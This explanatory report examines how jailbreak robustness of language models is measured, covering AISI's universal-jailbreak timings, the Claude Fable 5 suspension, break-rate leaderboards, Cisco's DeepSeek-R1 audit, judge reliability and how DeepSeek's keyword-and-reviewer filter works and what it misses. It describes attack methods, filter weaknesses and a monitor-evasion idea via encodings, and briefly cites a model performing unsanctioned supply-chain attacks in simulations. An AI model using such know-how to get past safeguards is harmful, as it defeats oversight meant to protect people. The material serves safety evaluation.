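The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested safeguards with the leading companies, and it defines a universal jailbreak more strictly than HiddenLayer did. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, a universal jailbreak must reliably extract forbidden information, and the answers must be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This excludes jailbreaks that produce only confused or useless text. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

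The time AISI needed to find universal jailbreaks in those systems varied greatly. Xander Davies, of the institute's jailbreaking team, gave further figures in a talk. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) called expert time a "pretty rough" measure.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
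| One model, two kinds of request | About 10 minutes for other harmful content | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first comparison is a fortyfold increase in six months, but its two numbers measure different work. AISI spent ten minutes finding and applying a publicly known attack to break the earlier system, while the testers had to invent an attack for the later one. The earlier system might also have taken longer to break if nobody had published that attack. The comparison also has an error in the other direction. Davies explained that attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defences improve, so the later system probably faced a better-equipped team.

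Expert hours also measure only the time needed to discover a universal jailbreak, which other people can then reuse in minutes. Seven hours of expert work is therefore a modest barrier to a determined group, although AISI expected a novice to need far longer. The delay is more useful when the developer can find and fix the weakness before the jailbreak spreads. This is possible with a closed model, but the developer of an open model cannot recall weights it has already released.

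AISI tested whole systems, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from deliberation. It attributed the improvement to a combination of safety training such as deliberative alignment, real-time monitors such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It did not measure the contribution of each layer or name the two systems in the fortyfold comparison.

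Davies's comparison of two kinds of request on one model is more informative. Requests for help with a biological weapon took roughly thirty times as long to unlock as other harmful requests, although the model can think about both in the same way. General skill at reasoning about rules should have protected both, so the extra protection probably came from work aimed specifically at biology, as Davies also concluded. Part of the gap may have another cause, since AISI pointed out that subjects with fewer legitimate uses are easier to block without annoying ordinary users. A developer can write a simple, strict rule for such subjects, which is easier to apply with or without a long chain of thought.

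Davies recalled an early hope that models would become smart enough to understand the situation and refuse to be tricked. To check this, AISI compared attack results from a public competition, run with Gray Swan, with the models' scores on a difficult science benchmark called GPQA. The relationship was positive but weak, with $R^2 = 0.097$, so GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. GPQA scores don't measure how long a model deliberates, so the result does not contradict the experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, who varied how much a single model reasoned. But it is a reason not to rely on general progress in capability to solve the problem. AISI also described how a more capable model might be easier to attack, if it can converse in an encoding or language that the weaker model monitoring it cannot understand.

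AISI later tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reported. The protections OpenAI listed for GPT-5.5 included safety training, a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual accounts, and trust-based access.

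OpenAI responded with several updates, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final fix, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. AISI therefore showed that a universal jailbreak existed in the version it attacked, but not whether the jailbreak still worked after the fix. The test also didn't include the risk of losing account access, which a real attacker might have faced during those six hours of attempts.

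Another outside tester, the research organisation FAR.AI, obtained similar results. In a newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), it announced that it had found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, including for chemical and biological risks, and had worked with both companies to reduce them. Davies described similar cooperation on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, with AISI finding attacks, reporting them and helping to fix them. This work improves the safeguards but makes the published record harder to interpret, because a vulnerability may already be fixed when the public learns of it.

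### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a jailbreak led to Anthropic suspending Claude Fable 5, although the company considered the jailbreak minor. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June with extensive safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

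In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock:

- A minor jailbreak gets past the filter but obtains only help that is probably harmless, which the filter blocks as a precaution.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of them.

Anthropic placed Amazon's method in the minor group. When it repeated the work, every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On that evidence, the method gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, a founder of bug bounty programmes who had read the Amazon report, described the method in Techzine's *Fix this code*, which called the "so-called" jailbreak surprisingly simple.

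Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that both models returned with added restrictions. The main change was a new classifier that acts as an external filter. Anthropic reported that it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags innocent programming requests more often. The 99 per cent figure applies only to that technique, and Anthropic did not claim that Fable 5 itself had learned to reason better about such requests.

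Anthropic also said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but acknowledged that full robustness is probably impossible. The public had been able to use the model for about three days by then. Experts had tested it as well, but outsiders had had little time to search, especially given that AISI had needed hours of specialist work for other systems. Anthropic then opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks.

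On 5 December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's complaint that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still works and that nobody answers emails about it. The researcher had described several such methods in July, with collaborators from the SEI CERT security group. The complaint is one person's account and does not establish a universal jailbreak.

The Fable 5 dispute led Anthropic to propose a severity scale with several partners, including Amazon. The scale rates jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily someone can obtain them. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, November 2026) reported a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, modelled on the scores that security professionals give to software flaws.

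Such a scale would distinguish between cases that are all called "jailbreaks". Shimony's o3-mini exchange would score low on added capability, if OpenAI was right that the information was already public. HiddenLayer's prompt would score high for breadth and, because the company published it, for availability, but the report doesn't give enough evidence to score its added capability. AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 was very broad but hard to obtain, because experts took six hours to develop it.

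### Costs and break rates in 2026

Jailbreak difficulty can also be measured in money rather than expert hours. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It tested them under identical conditions, using another AI model to generate the jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, but the tests did not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

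"Held" means only that this automated search did not break them; a skilled person working through a long conversation might succeed. The difference between providers is still striking, and the presence of a chain of thought cannot explain it, because all four companies sell models that reason before answering. FAR.AI ranked the models' safeguards and launched the ranking with a proposed minimum standard built from defences that some developers already use. It evidently thinks the companies with weaker results could have added such defences.

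OpenAI ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.6. According to its safety report for the model, the search used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI planned to continue the search after release, and to reproduce, mitigate and retest jailbreaks as people reported them. This process resembles the inner maximization in adversarial training. Like the refusal prompts that OpenAI added for o3, it also suggests that the company does not rely on the strong form of its claim.

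For the newest models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The one-attempt figures below come from the tracker, and the others are calculated from them, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical, 1 attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, 1 attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
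| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

The assumption of independence is as rough here as in OpenAI's trial with human attackers. The calculated figures may be too high if some requests are much better defended than others. Even so, a rate of 1 or 2 per cent per attempt offers limited protection when attackers can easily try many times.

Gray Swan's headline rates also do not show what stopped the failed attempts, because they combine refusals by the model with any blocks by a filter. By contrast, when AISI evaluated GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the series, for unsanctioned behaviour, it switched off the separate cyber classifiers that OpenAI runs with the model to see what the model would attempt without intervention (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

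The rates also don't show whether a universal jailbreak exists. From 16 to 27 November 2026, Gray Swan held a public contest in which break rates per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model, but together they recorded 157,308 breaks, an average of 133 each. They may have been reusing methods that worked on many requests or several models, which would make those methods at least semi-universal. The overall break rate of 2.8 per cent across 5.7 million attempts would hide this, because it averages the results of the few methods that worked with all the failed attempts.

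## The Cisco and University of Pennsylvania audit of DeepSeek-R1

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek-R1's release, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported a 100 per cent attack success rate against the model. That rate was a share of requests, and the attacker could try many prompts on each one, so it is not directly comparable with Gray Swan's overall break rate of 2.8 per cent, which was a share of attempts. The result is good evidence that R1 could not withstand one strong attack, but poor evidence that learning to reason had made the model less safe.

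### How the audit worked

The Cisco researchers came from Robust Intelligence, a security company that Cisco had bought the year before. According to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, they compared six models. R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview were reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered without a long chain of thought.

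Cisco sampled 50 requests from HarmBench and ran an automated attack program on each. The program succeeded on a request if it found at least one prompt that got the model to comply. Software detected refusals, and people checked the apparent jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50, so the attack cost under a dollar per request on average, even if all the money was spent on R1.

The researchers set each model's temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 the model almost always picks the most likely next word. Cisco called this the most conservative setting and chose it to make the results reproducible. A real attacker might succeed more often by resending failed prompts at an ordinary temperature, where the model's answers vary.

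*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that HarmBench contains 510 requests, 400 of them text only. The text requests are of three types: standard, copyright and contextual. Cisco said its sample came from these 400, but in a later paper the same team specified 50 standard requests. This fits Cisco's remark that the sample covered six categories of harm, since HarmBench has seven and one is copyright. The audit therefore probably left out the contextual requests, whose realistic framing can make jailbreaks more successful.

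### Results for the six models

Cisco presented the comparison in a chart. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* reported the rate for Llama. Fisher (2025) reported the rate for GPT-4o in *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”*. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reported the rates for Claude and o1-preview. The Gemini figure below comes from the team's later paper. The counts and intervals are calculated from the percentages.

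| Model | Reasoning model | Requests jailbroken, of 50 | Attack success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 32 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

A perfect score on 50 requests does not establish that the attack would work on every similar request. Suppose that it works on a share $p$ of them. The chance of 50 successes in a row is $p^{50}$, and the lower end of the interval is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 2.5 per cent:

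$$p^{50}=0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.025^{1/50}\approx 0.929.$$

So the audit is compatible with a model that would have resisted the attack on up to 7 per cent of such requests. For o1-preview's 13 successes, the interval has two ends to find. At the lower end, $p_L$, the chance of 13 or more successes is 2.5 per cent, and at the upper end, $p_U$, so is the chance of 13 or fewer:

$$\sum_{k=13}^{50}\binom{50}{k}p_L^{k}(1-p_L)^{50-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{13}\binom{50}{k}p_U^{k}(1-p_U)^{50-k}=0.025.$$

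The solutions are about 0.146 and 0.403. Even with so few requests, the gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be due to chance.

The gap between R1 and Llama may be due to chance. Their results differed on only two requests, assuming both models faced the same 50. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of those two would be equally likely to go either way, and both would count against R1 a quarter of the time. R1 and GPT-4o differed on seven requests, and by the same reasoning all seven would count against R1 only once in 128 times, so that difference is probably real. Fisher noted that R1 had not done considerably worse than either model, although Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly" with the others.

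An attack this strong also can't show which of two models is weaker if it succeeds on nearly every request to both. A milder attack might have shown a clear difference between R1 and Llama, or shown them to be equal.

### The promised follow-up and a second figure for o1-preview

Cisco did not publish the attack program with its post but promised a further report. That report, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik et al., 2025), appeared with the code four days later, on 4 February 2025. It describes the program and repeats the result for R1. Cisco (2025) confirmed in its February roundup of security research that the paper expands on the DeepSeek post.

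The paper's rates for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama match those in the audit. For o1-preview, Sabbaghi and colleagues reported 56 per cent, compared with 26 per cent in the audit. They tried nine attack settings on o1-preview, and none produced 26 per cent. In the main text they compared their 56 per cent with OpenAI's reported rate of 16 per cent and did not mention Cisco's figure. They may have improved the attack on o1-preview between the two publications, but that is a guess.

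The change matters because journalists had used o1-preview as the example of a safe reasoning model. Cisco wrote that o1 blocked a majority of attacks, but in the paper the attack succeeded against it on 28 of 50 requests. By the later figure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not deliberate at length, was the most resistant of the six models. The exact confidence interval for 28 successes, 41 to 70 per cent, overlaps Claude's, so the order of the two is uncertain, but the audit no longer supports the idea that deliberation put o1-preview ahead of the rest.

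Sabbaghi and colleagues also attacked Cygnet, a variant of Llama 3 with a strict safety filter. Their best setting succeeded on one request out of 50. They attributed the low success rate to the filter, which blocked almost all their attempts.

### Did R1's training compromise its safety?

Cisco suggested that R1's cost-efficient training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods it named were reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation, and distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one).

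Distillation is the easiest of these to rule out. Cisco itself explained that DeepSeek used it to make smaller models from the full 671-billion-parameter R1. Distillation came too late to affect the full model, and if Cisco tested one of the smaller models instead, the result is not about R1.

Reinforcement learning and self-evaluation are possible causes, but the audit provides little evidence for them. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview to reason at length, yet o1-preview resisted the attack much better than R1 did. By either of the two published figures, the attack failed on many of the requests sent to o1-preview. Llama 3.1 405B had no such training but did almost as badly as R1.

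"Compromised" also implies that the training damaged safety mechanisms the model already had. To test this, Cisco needed a non-reasoning model built on the same base, and DeepSeek-V3, the natural choice, was available. If V3 had resisted the attack much better than R1, the added training would have been a plausible cause. If V3 had done just as badly, there would have been little safety for the reasoning training to compromise. Cisco did not include V3, so its audit cannot show which was the case.

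The simpler explanation is that DeepSeek neglected safety, and DJ Sampath, a vice-president at Cisco, came close to saying so. TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* quotes him as saying that DeepSeek's investment had "perhaps not gone into" safety and security. That would fit DeepSeek's release announcement, which didn't mention safety training.

Krishna, Galinkin and Rastogi have since made the kind of comparison that Cisco's audit lacked, testing the base and reasoning versions of three model families with 35 probes covering seven types of attack. In *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), they report that attacks succeeded slightly less often against the reasoning versions, at an average rate of 42.51 per cent compared with 45.53 per cent for the base versions. A difference of three points across so few models is weak evidence that reasoning helps, but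 the results show no sign of the general harm that Cisco suspected.

The clearest counterexample is Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and on and kept everything else the same. When attackers could adapt over several turns, their success rate was 88.30 per cent without reasoning and 43.47 per cent with it. For single prompts, it fell from 34.15 to 23.98 per cent. Each model faced roughly 465 multi-turn attacks, so chance can't explain the 45-point gap. This is only one model, and more than four in ten multi-turn attacks still succeeded with reasoning on, but the result supports the weak form of OpenAI's claim and counts against the view that reasoning undermines safety.

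Cisco had a commercial reason to stress R1's weakness. Its post recommended that businesses use third-party guardrails, and described the attack as similar to the testing in AI Defense, a product Cisco sells. This is a reason to be sceptical of the post's explanation of the results, which went beyond the data and helped make the case for the product. It doesn't cast doubt on the 50 successful attacks, since the team later published its code and others can repeat the test.

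### Attempts and the strength of the attack

Attack success rates from different audits aren't directly comparable because they depend heavily on how hard each tester tried. In the follow-up paper's standard setting, the attack program generated 240 prompts for each request, and the researchers tried all of them on the target in the strongest form of the attack.

If Cisco used this setting on R1, and attempts are independent with the same chance $q$ of success, the chance of at least one success on a request is $1-(1-q)^{240}$. A $q$ of about 1.1 per cent is enough to bring this to 92.9 per cent, the lower end of R1's interval. The 100 per cent result is therefore compatible with a model that refuses nearly 99 attempts in 100. Other tests suggest that R1 did much worse, but Cisco's rate alone could not establish that.

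Some press reports confused the requests with the jailbreak attempts. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, wrote that the researchers had used 50 common jailbreak prompts and that o1-preview gave harmful answers 26 per cent of the time. In fact, the 50 items were requests, the program wrote the jailbreaks, and a request could count as a success even if o1-preview had refused many attempts at it.

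Sabbaghi and colleagues tried several attacks on the same models to measure how much the choice of attack matters. The ranges below cover versions of their own attack that they developed against different open-weight models and then transferred to the target.

| Model | Two older automated attacks | New attack, one prompt per request | New attack, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 92% and 90% | 34–56% | 84–96% |
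| GPT-4o | 62% and 88% | 28–42% | 78–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% and 50% | 12–18% | 54–66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% and 28% | 2–4% | 10–36% |
| o1-preview | 16% and 20% | 10–14% | 6–56% |

Within any one column, o1-preview did much better than Llama, but comparing Llama's 34 per cent in one column with o1-preview's 56 per cent in another would make Llama look safer. Even a fair comparison can depend on the attack, since o1-preview resisted the older attacks slightly better than Claude did but was more vulnerable to the strongest new one. The team had no time to try the older attacks on R1, so R1 can't be compared with the other models in the first two columns.

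The number of attempts matters even when the attacker only repeats a plain request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta. None of the answers counted as harmful when they sent each request once, but when they sent each one 100 times at an ordinary sampling temperature, an automatic judge using StrongREJECT's scoring rules found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

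In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in fiction. Against Vicuna, rewriting initially led by 64 per cent to 32. They then cut rewriting from five separate searches to one and let the fictional attack produce five answers instead of one, and the fictional attack led by 66 per cent to 16. Because they changed both the number of answers and the structure of the search, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of attempts, but it does show that a ranking of attacks can depend on a setting that many readers would not check.

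### Which requests, and how long a conversation

HarmBench tests a model with a single prompt and a single response. Conley and Chang argued that an attack success rate measured this way "may be an insufficient basis" for decisions about safety. They tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each, then with multi-turn attacks.

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
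| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Nova 2 Lite was the most resistant of the 15 models over several turns but far more vulnerable than GPT-5.4 to single prompts, so the two models' order reverses between the tests. Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models found multi-turn rates two to ten times as high as single-prompt rates, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). No fixed factor can convert one kind of rate into the other, because two of the models in the table differ in opposite directions.

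The subject of the requests has a similarly large effect. Across Conley and Chang's 15 models, multi-turn attacks succeeded 3.70 per cent of the time on requests about bomb threats and 61.33 per cent of the time on those about murder. Neither figure is precise, because each rests on at most 75 attacks, but an auditor could still change the overall rate a great deal by including more requests about one subject. Conley and Chang also chose deliberately difficult prompts for some sensitive subjects, and warned against reading their rates as estimates of how often such failures occur in real use.

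Filters are another difference between the audits. Sabbaghi and colleagues said they attacked Llama without Llama Guard, Meta's separate filter. Cisco did not say whether it reached R1 through DeepSeek's service, whose filter DeepSeek later tested, or ran a private copy.

### Is an affirmative answer a useful one?

Cisco wrote that R1 had given "an affirmative answer" to every request. An attacker needs an answer complete enough to use, and Souly and colleagues had found that jailbreaks often fail to produce one. Studies of jailbreak measurement from 2026 give an idea of how large the gap between affirmative and usable answers can be.

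Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models and judged the results in three ways. The simplest judge searched each answer for phrases of refusal and counted a success if it found none. The second was a trained classifier that scored how risky the answer was. The third was a language model that followed the StrongREJECT scoring rules and checked how specific and convincing the answer was. For an attack that translated requests into less widely spoken languages, the judges disagreed completely:

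| Judge | Successes, of 150 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 144 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 94 | 62.7% |
| StrongREJECT rules | 4 | 2.7% |

The researchers read 50 of the final answers and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. This attack ranked best of the eight by the first method and worst by the third.

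Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the judges in *JailMeter*. They sent 60 harmful questions to GPT-4o mini using 11 jailbreak methods and discarded the answers that contained refusal phrases. They then labelled 330 of the remaining answers by hand, counting a success only if the model had understood the question and answered it completely. Their published statistics imply that 73 of the 330, or 22 per cent, met this standard, although none contained a refusal phrase.

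Eight existing judges agreed with the human labels between 29 and 81 per cent of the time. Since 78 per cent of the answers were failures, a judge could reach 78 per cent agreement by rejecting every answer, and one of the eight did exactly this. The least accurate judge accepted about 305 of the 330 answers, which would give an attack success rate of 92 per cent, compared with 22 per cent according to the human labels.

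JailMeter, the researchers' own judge, extracts the parts of an answer that bear on the original question, then decides whether they amount to a full reply. It agreed with the human labels 97.27 per cent of the time. This comparison somewhat favours JailMeter, because Huang and colleagues designed it to the same standard they used for the labels, whereas some of the other judges were designed to detect breaches of a safety policy. Most of the other judges counted too many successes, but the one that follows StrongREJECT's rules missed about three-quarters of the real ones. Nguyen and colleagues' figure of 2.7 per cent may therefore be too low, although their reading of the translated answers suggests that the true figure was still small.

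These results matter for the audit of R1 because Sabbaghi and colleagues used HarmBench's automatic judge, and Huang and colleagues tested two versions of it. For both versions, only about 53 per cent of the answers the judge accepted met the human standard. Sabbaghi and colleagues also verified every proposed jailbreak by hand, and without that check R1's 100 per cent would be hard to trust. However, they did not state in the main text whether an answer had to be correct or complete to pass.

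The 22 per cent from GPT-4o mini should not be applied to R1. Huang and colleagues found that larger models could be more vulnerable because they followed complicated jailbreak instructions that confused smaller ones. R1 is much more capable than GPT-4o mini, so more of its affirmative answers were probably useful. Cisco could have settled the matter by asking experts to grade R1's 50 answers for accuracy.

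### Other early audits of R1

Several other security companies examined DeepSeek's models in the weeks after the release. KELA published its findings four days before Cisco and called R1 "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that KELA's researchers had obtained instructions for ransomware, toxins and explosives, among other things. It quoted examples of R1's output but gave no success rate.

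In *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested three known jailbreak techniques in seven scenarios, including phishing, malware and drug production. All three techniques worked, but Unit 42 claimed "high bypass/jailbreak rates" without publishing any. It also tested one of the smaller distilled models instead of R1 itself. Its researchers saw no reason to expect DeepSeek's web service to behave differently, but the service had a filter and used a much larger model.

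Alex Polyakov, head of the security company Adversa AI, said that "every single method worked flawlessly" on DeepSeek's model. TweakTown quoted him as adding that many of the methods had been public for years. If so, R1 failed even against known jailbreaks, an easier kind of test on which o1 had done well. The quotation does not include the number of methods or requests, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

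Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, published pass rates for R1 in its *DeepSeek R1 Security Report* (2025). The report covers more than 1,600 probes in 39 categories, and R1 passed 53.5 per cent on average. It passed 75.56 per cent of the probes for hate speech but only 28.89 per cent of those about weapons of mass destruction. It passed none of the probes in a set of known jailbreaks named after Pliny.

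Promptfoo's average failure rate of 46.5 per cent is compatible with Cisco's 100 per cent because the two tests measured different things. Promptfoo averaged results over fixed probes, including some that tested whether R1 would make unauthorized contractual commitments, which it usually refused to do. Cisco's program kept looking for a prompt that worked. The Promptfoo result closest to Cisco's is R1's complete failure on the Pliny set, which suggests that an attacker did not need an elaborate search program to jailbreak R1.

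## DeepSeek's own jailbreak test of R1, with and without its filter

In September 2025, DeepSeek published its own jailbreak results for R1, which showed how often the model refused a single jailbreak prompt. Cisco's 100 per cent figure had not shown this. Without the filter that DeepSeek runs around its own service, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9 per cent of jailbreak prompts and rejected only 1.9 per cent. With the filter, the unsafe share fell to 4.3 per cent.

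DeepSeek published the results in a safety report in the supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The company added details about safety in response to peer reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The test includes DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model missing from Cisco's audit.

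### How the test worked

DeepSeek sorted content risks into 28 subcategories under four headings: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour, and moral and ethical issues. It wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each subcategory and translated them into English, which gave $28\times20\times2=1{,}120$ questions. For the jailbreak test, it randomly combined these questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. About 2.5 million combinations are possible, and DeepSeek did not say how many it ran.

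A version of GPT-4o from November 2024 judged the answers and gave each one of three labels:

- An unsafe answer falls short of ethical and safety standards.
- A safe answer responds to the question, acknowledges the risk and gives suitable warnings.
- A rejected question gets only an irrelevant refusal from the model or an automatic one from a filter.

DeepSeek ranks rejection below a safe answer, which can warn the user, and above an unsafe one. It checked a sample of the judge's labels against human assessments and found more than 95 per cent agreement. For the jailbreak test, it changed the judge's instructions to focus on manipulation, but gave no separate agreement figure for the new instructions.

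The safe shares in the table are calculated by subtracting the other two shares from 100. For o1 under jailbreak, for example, the safe share is $100-12.1-79.8=8.1$ per cent.

| System | Plain: unsafe | Plain: rejected | Plain: safe | Jailbreak: unsafe | Jailbreak: rejected | Jailbreak: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 85.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% | 51.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 40.6% | 12.1% | 79.8% | 8.1% |
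| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 60.9% | 30.4% | 57.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 80.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 74.3% | 36.4% | 8.9% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 69.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

Without its filter, R1's share of unsafe answers rose by 60.7 percentage points under jailbreak, more than three times the next largest increase, V3's. DeepSeek wrote that all the tested models gave more unsafe answers and rejected more questions when attacked. But in its own table, unfiltered R1 was the only system that rejected fewer questions, and neither filtered system gave more unsafe answers.

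DeepSeek attributed the weakness of open-weight models to the lack of a filter when people run them privately. That can't be the whole explanation for R1, because DeepSeek placed Qwen2.5 in the same group, and 29.7 per cent of Qwen2.5's responses under jailbreak were unsafe, about the same share as GPT-4o's.

### How the filter works

DeepSeek calls its filter a risk control system. It checks a conversation in four steps:

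1. After each round of conversation, the service compares the user's question with a list of keywords common in discussions of safety and ethics.
2. If a keyword matches, the service inserts the question and R1's answer into a review prompt and sends it to DeepSeek-V3. The prompt contains eleven safety standards.
3. V3 analyses the answer, then lists the standards it breaks, if any.
4. The service uses this review to decide whether to retract the exchange.

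The first standard given to V3 states that a question may be a jailbreak and that unsafe content counts as a violation even if the answer includes a disclaimer. Others cover weapons, cybercrime and self-harm, as well as topics many developers would not treat as dangerous, such as profanity and predictions of a stock market crash.

Comparing R1 with and without the filter isolates the filter's effect. Suppose that the filter only turns answers into rejections. Under jailbreak, it then blocked $(85.9-4.3)/85.9=95$ per cent of R1's unsafe answers, at the cost of $(12.2-8.4)/12.2=31$ per cent of its safe ones. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

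| Answers passed to the filter | Unsafe answers blocked | Safe answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| R1, plain questions | 66% | 7% |
| R1, jailbreak prompts | 95% | 31% |
| V3, plain questions | 70% | 7% |
| V3, jailbreak prompts | 94% | 6% |

The filter missed about a third of the unsafe answers to plain questions but very few of the unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts. This may be because a jailbreak template adds text to the question, which makes a keyword match more likely. The unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts may also have been more blatant. DeepSeek did not publish how many conversations matched the keyword list, so it's hard to tell whether the list or V3's review missed the unsafe answers that got through.

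As a result, jailbreak templates were counterproductive against the filtered service. R1 gave unsafe answers to 8.5 per cent of plain questions, twice the rate for the same questions with a template attached.

V3 is much better at spotting unsafe answers than at avoiding them. It gave unsafe answers to 36.4 per cent of jailbreak prompts, yet the filter that relies on it caught 94 per cent of those answers. As a reviewer, V3 is given written rules, a finished answer, and instructions to analyse that answer before giving a verdict. DeepSeek did not test which of these advantages mattered most. This review resembles the deliberation that OpenAI wanted from o1, except that a separate model does it after the answer is written.

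### R1 compared with V3

R1 and V3 share a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so differences between them must come from later training or from the long chain of thought that R1 writes. R1's share of unsafe answers was 7.6 percentage points higher than V3's on plain questions and 49.5 points higher under jailbreak.

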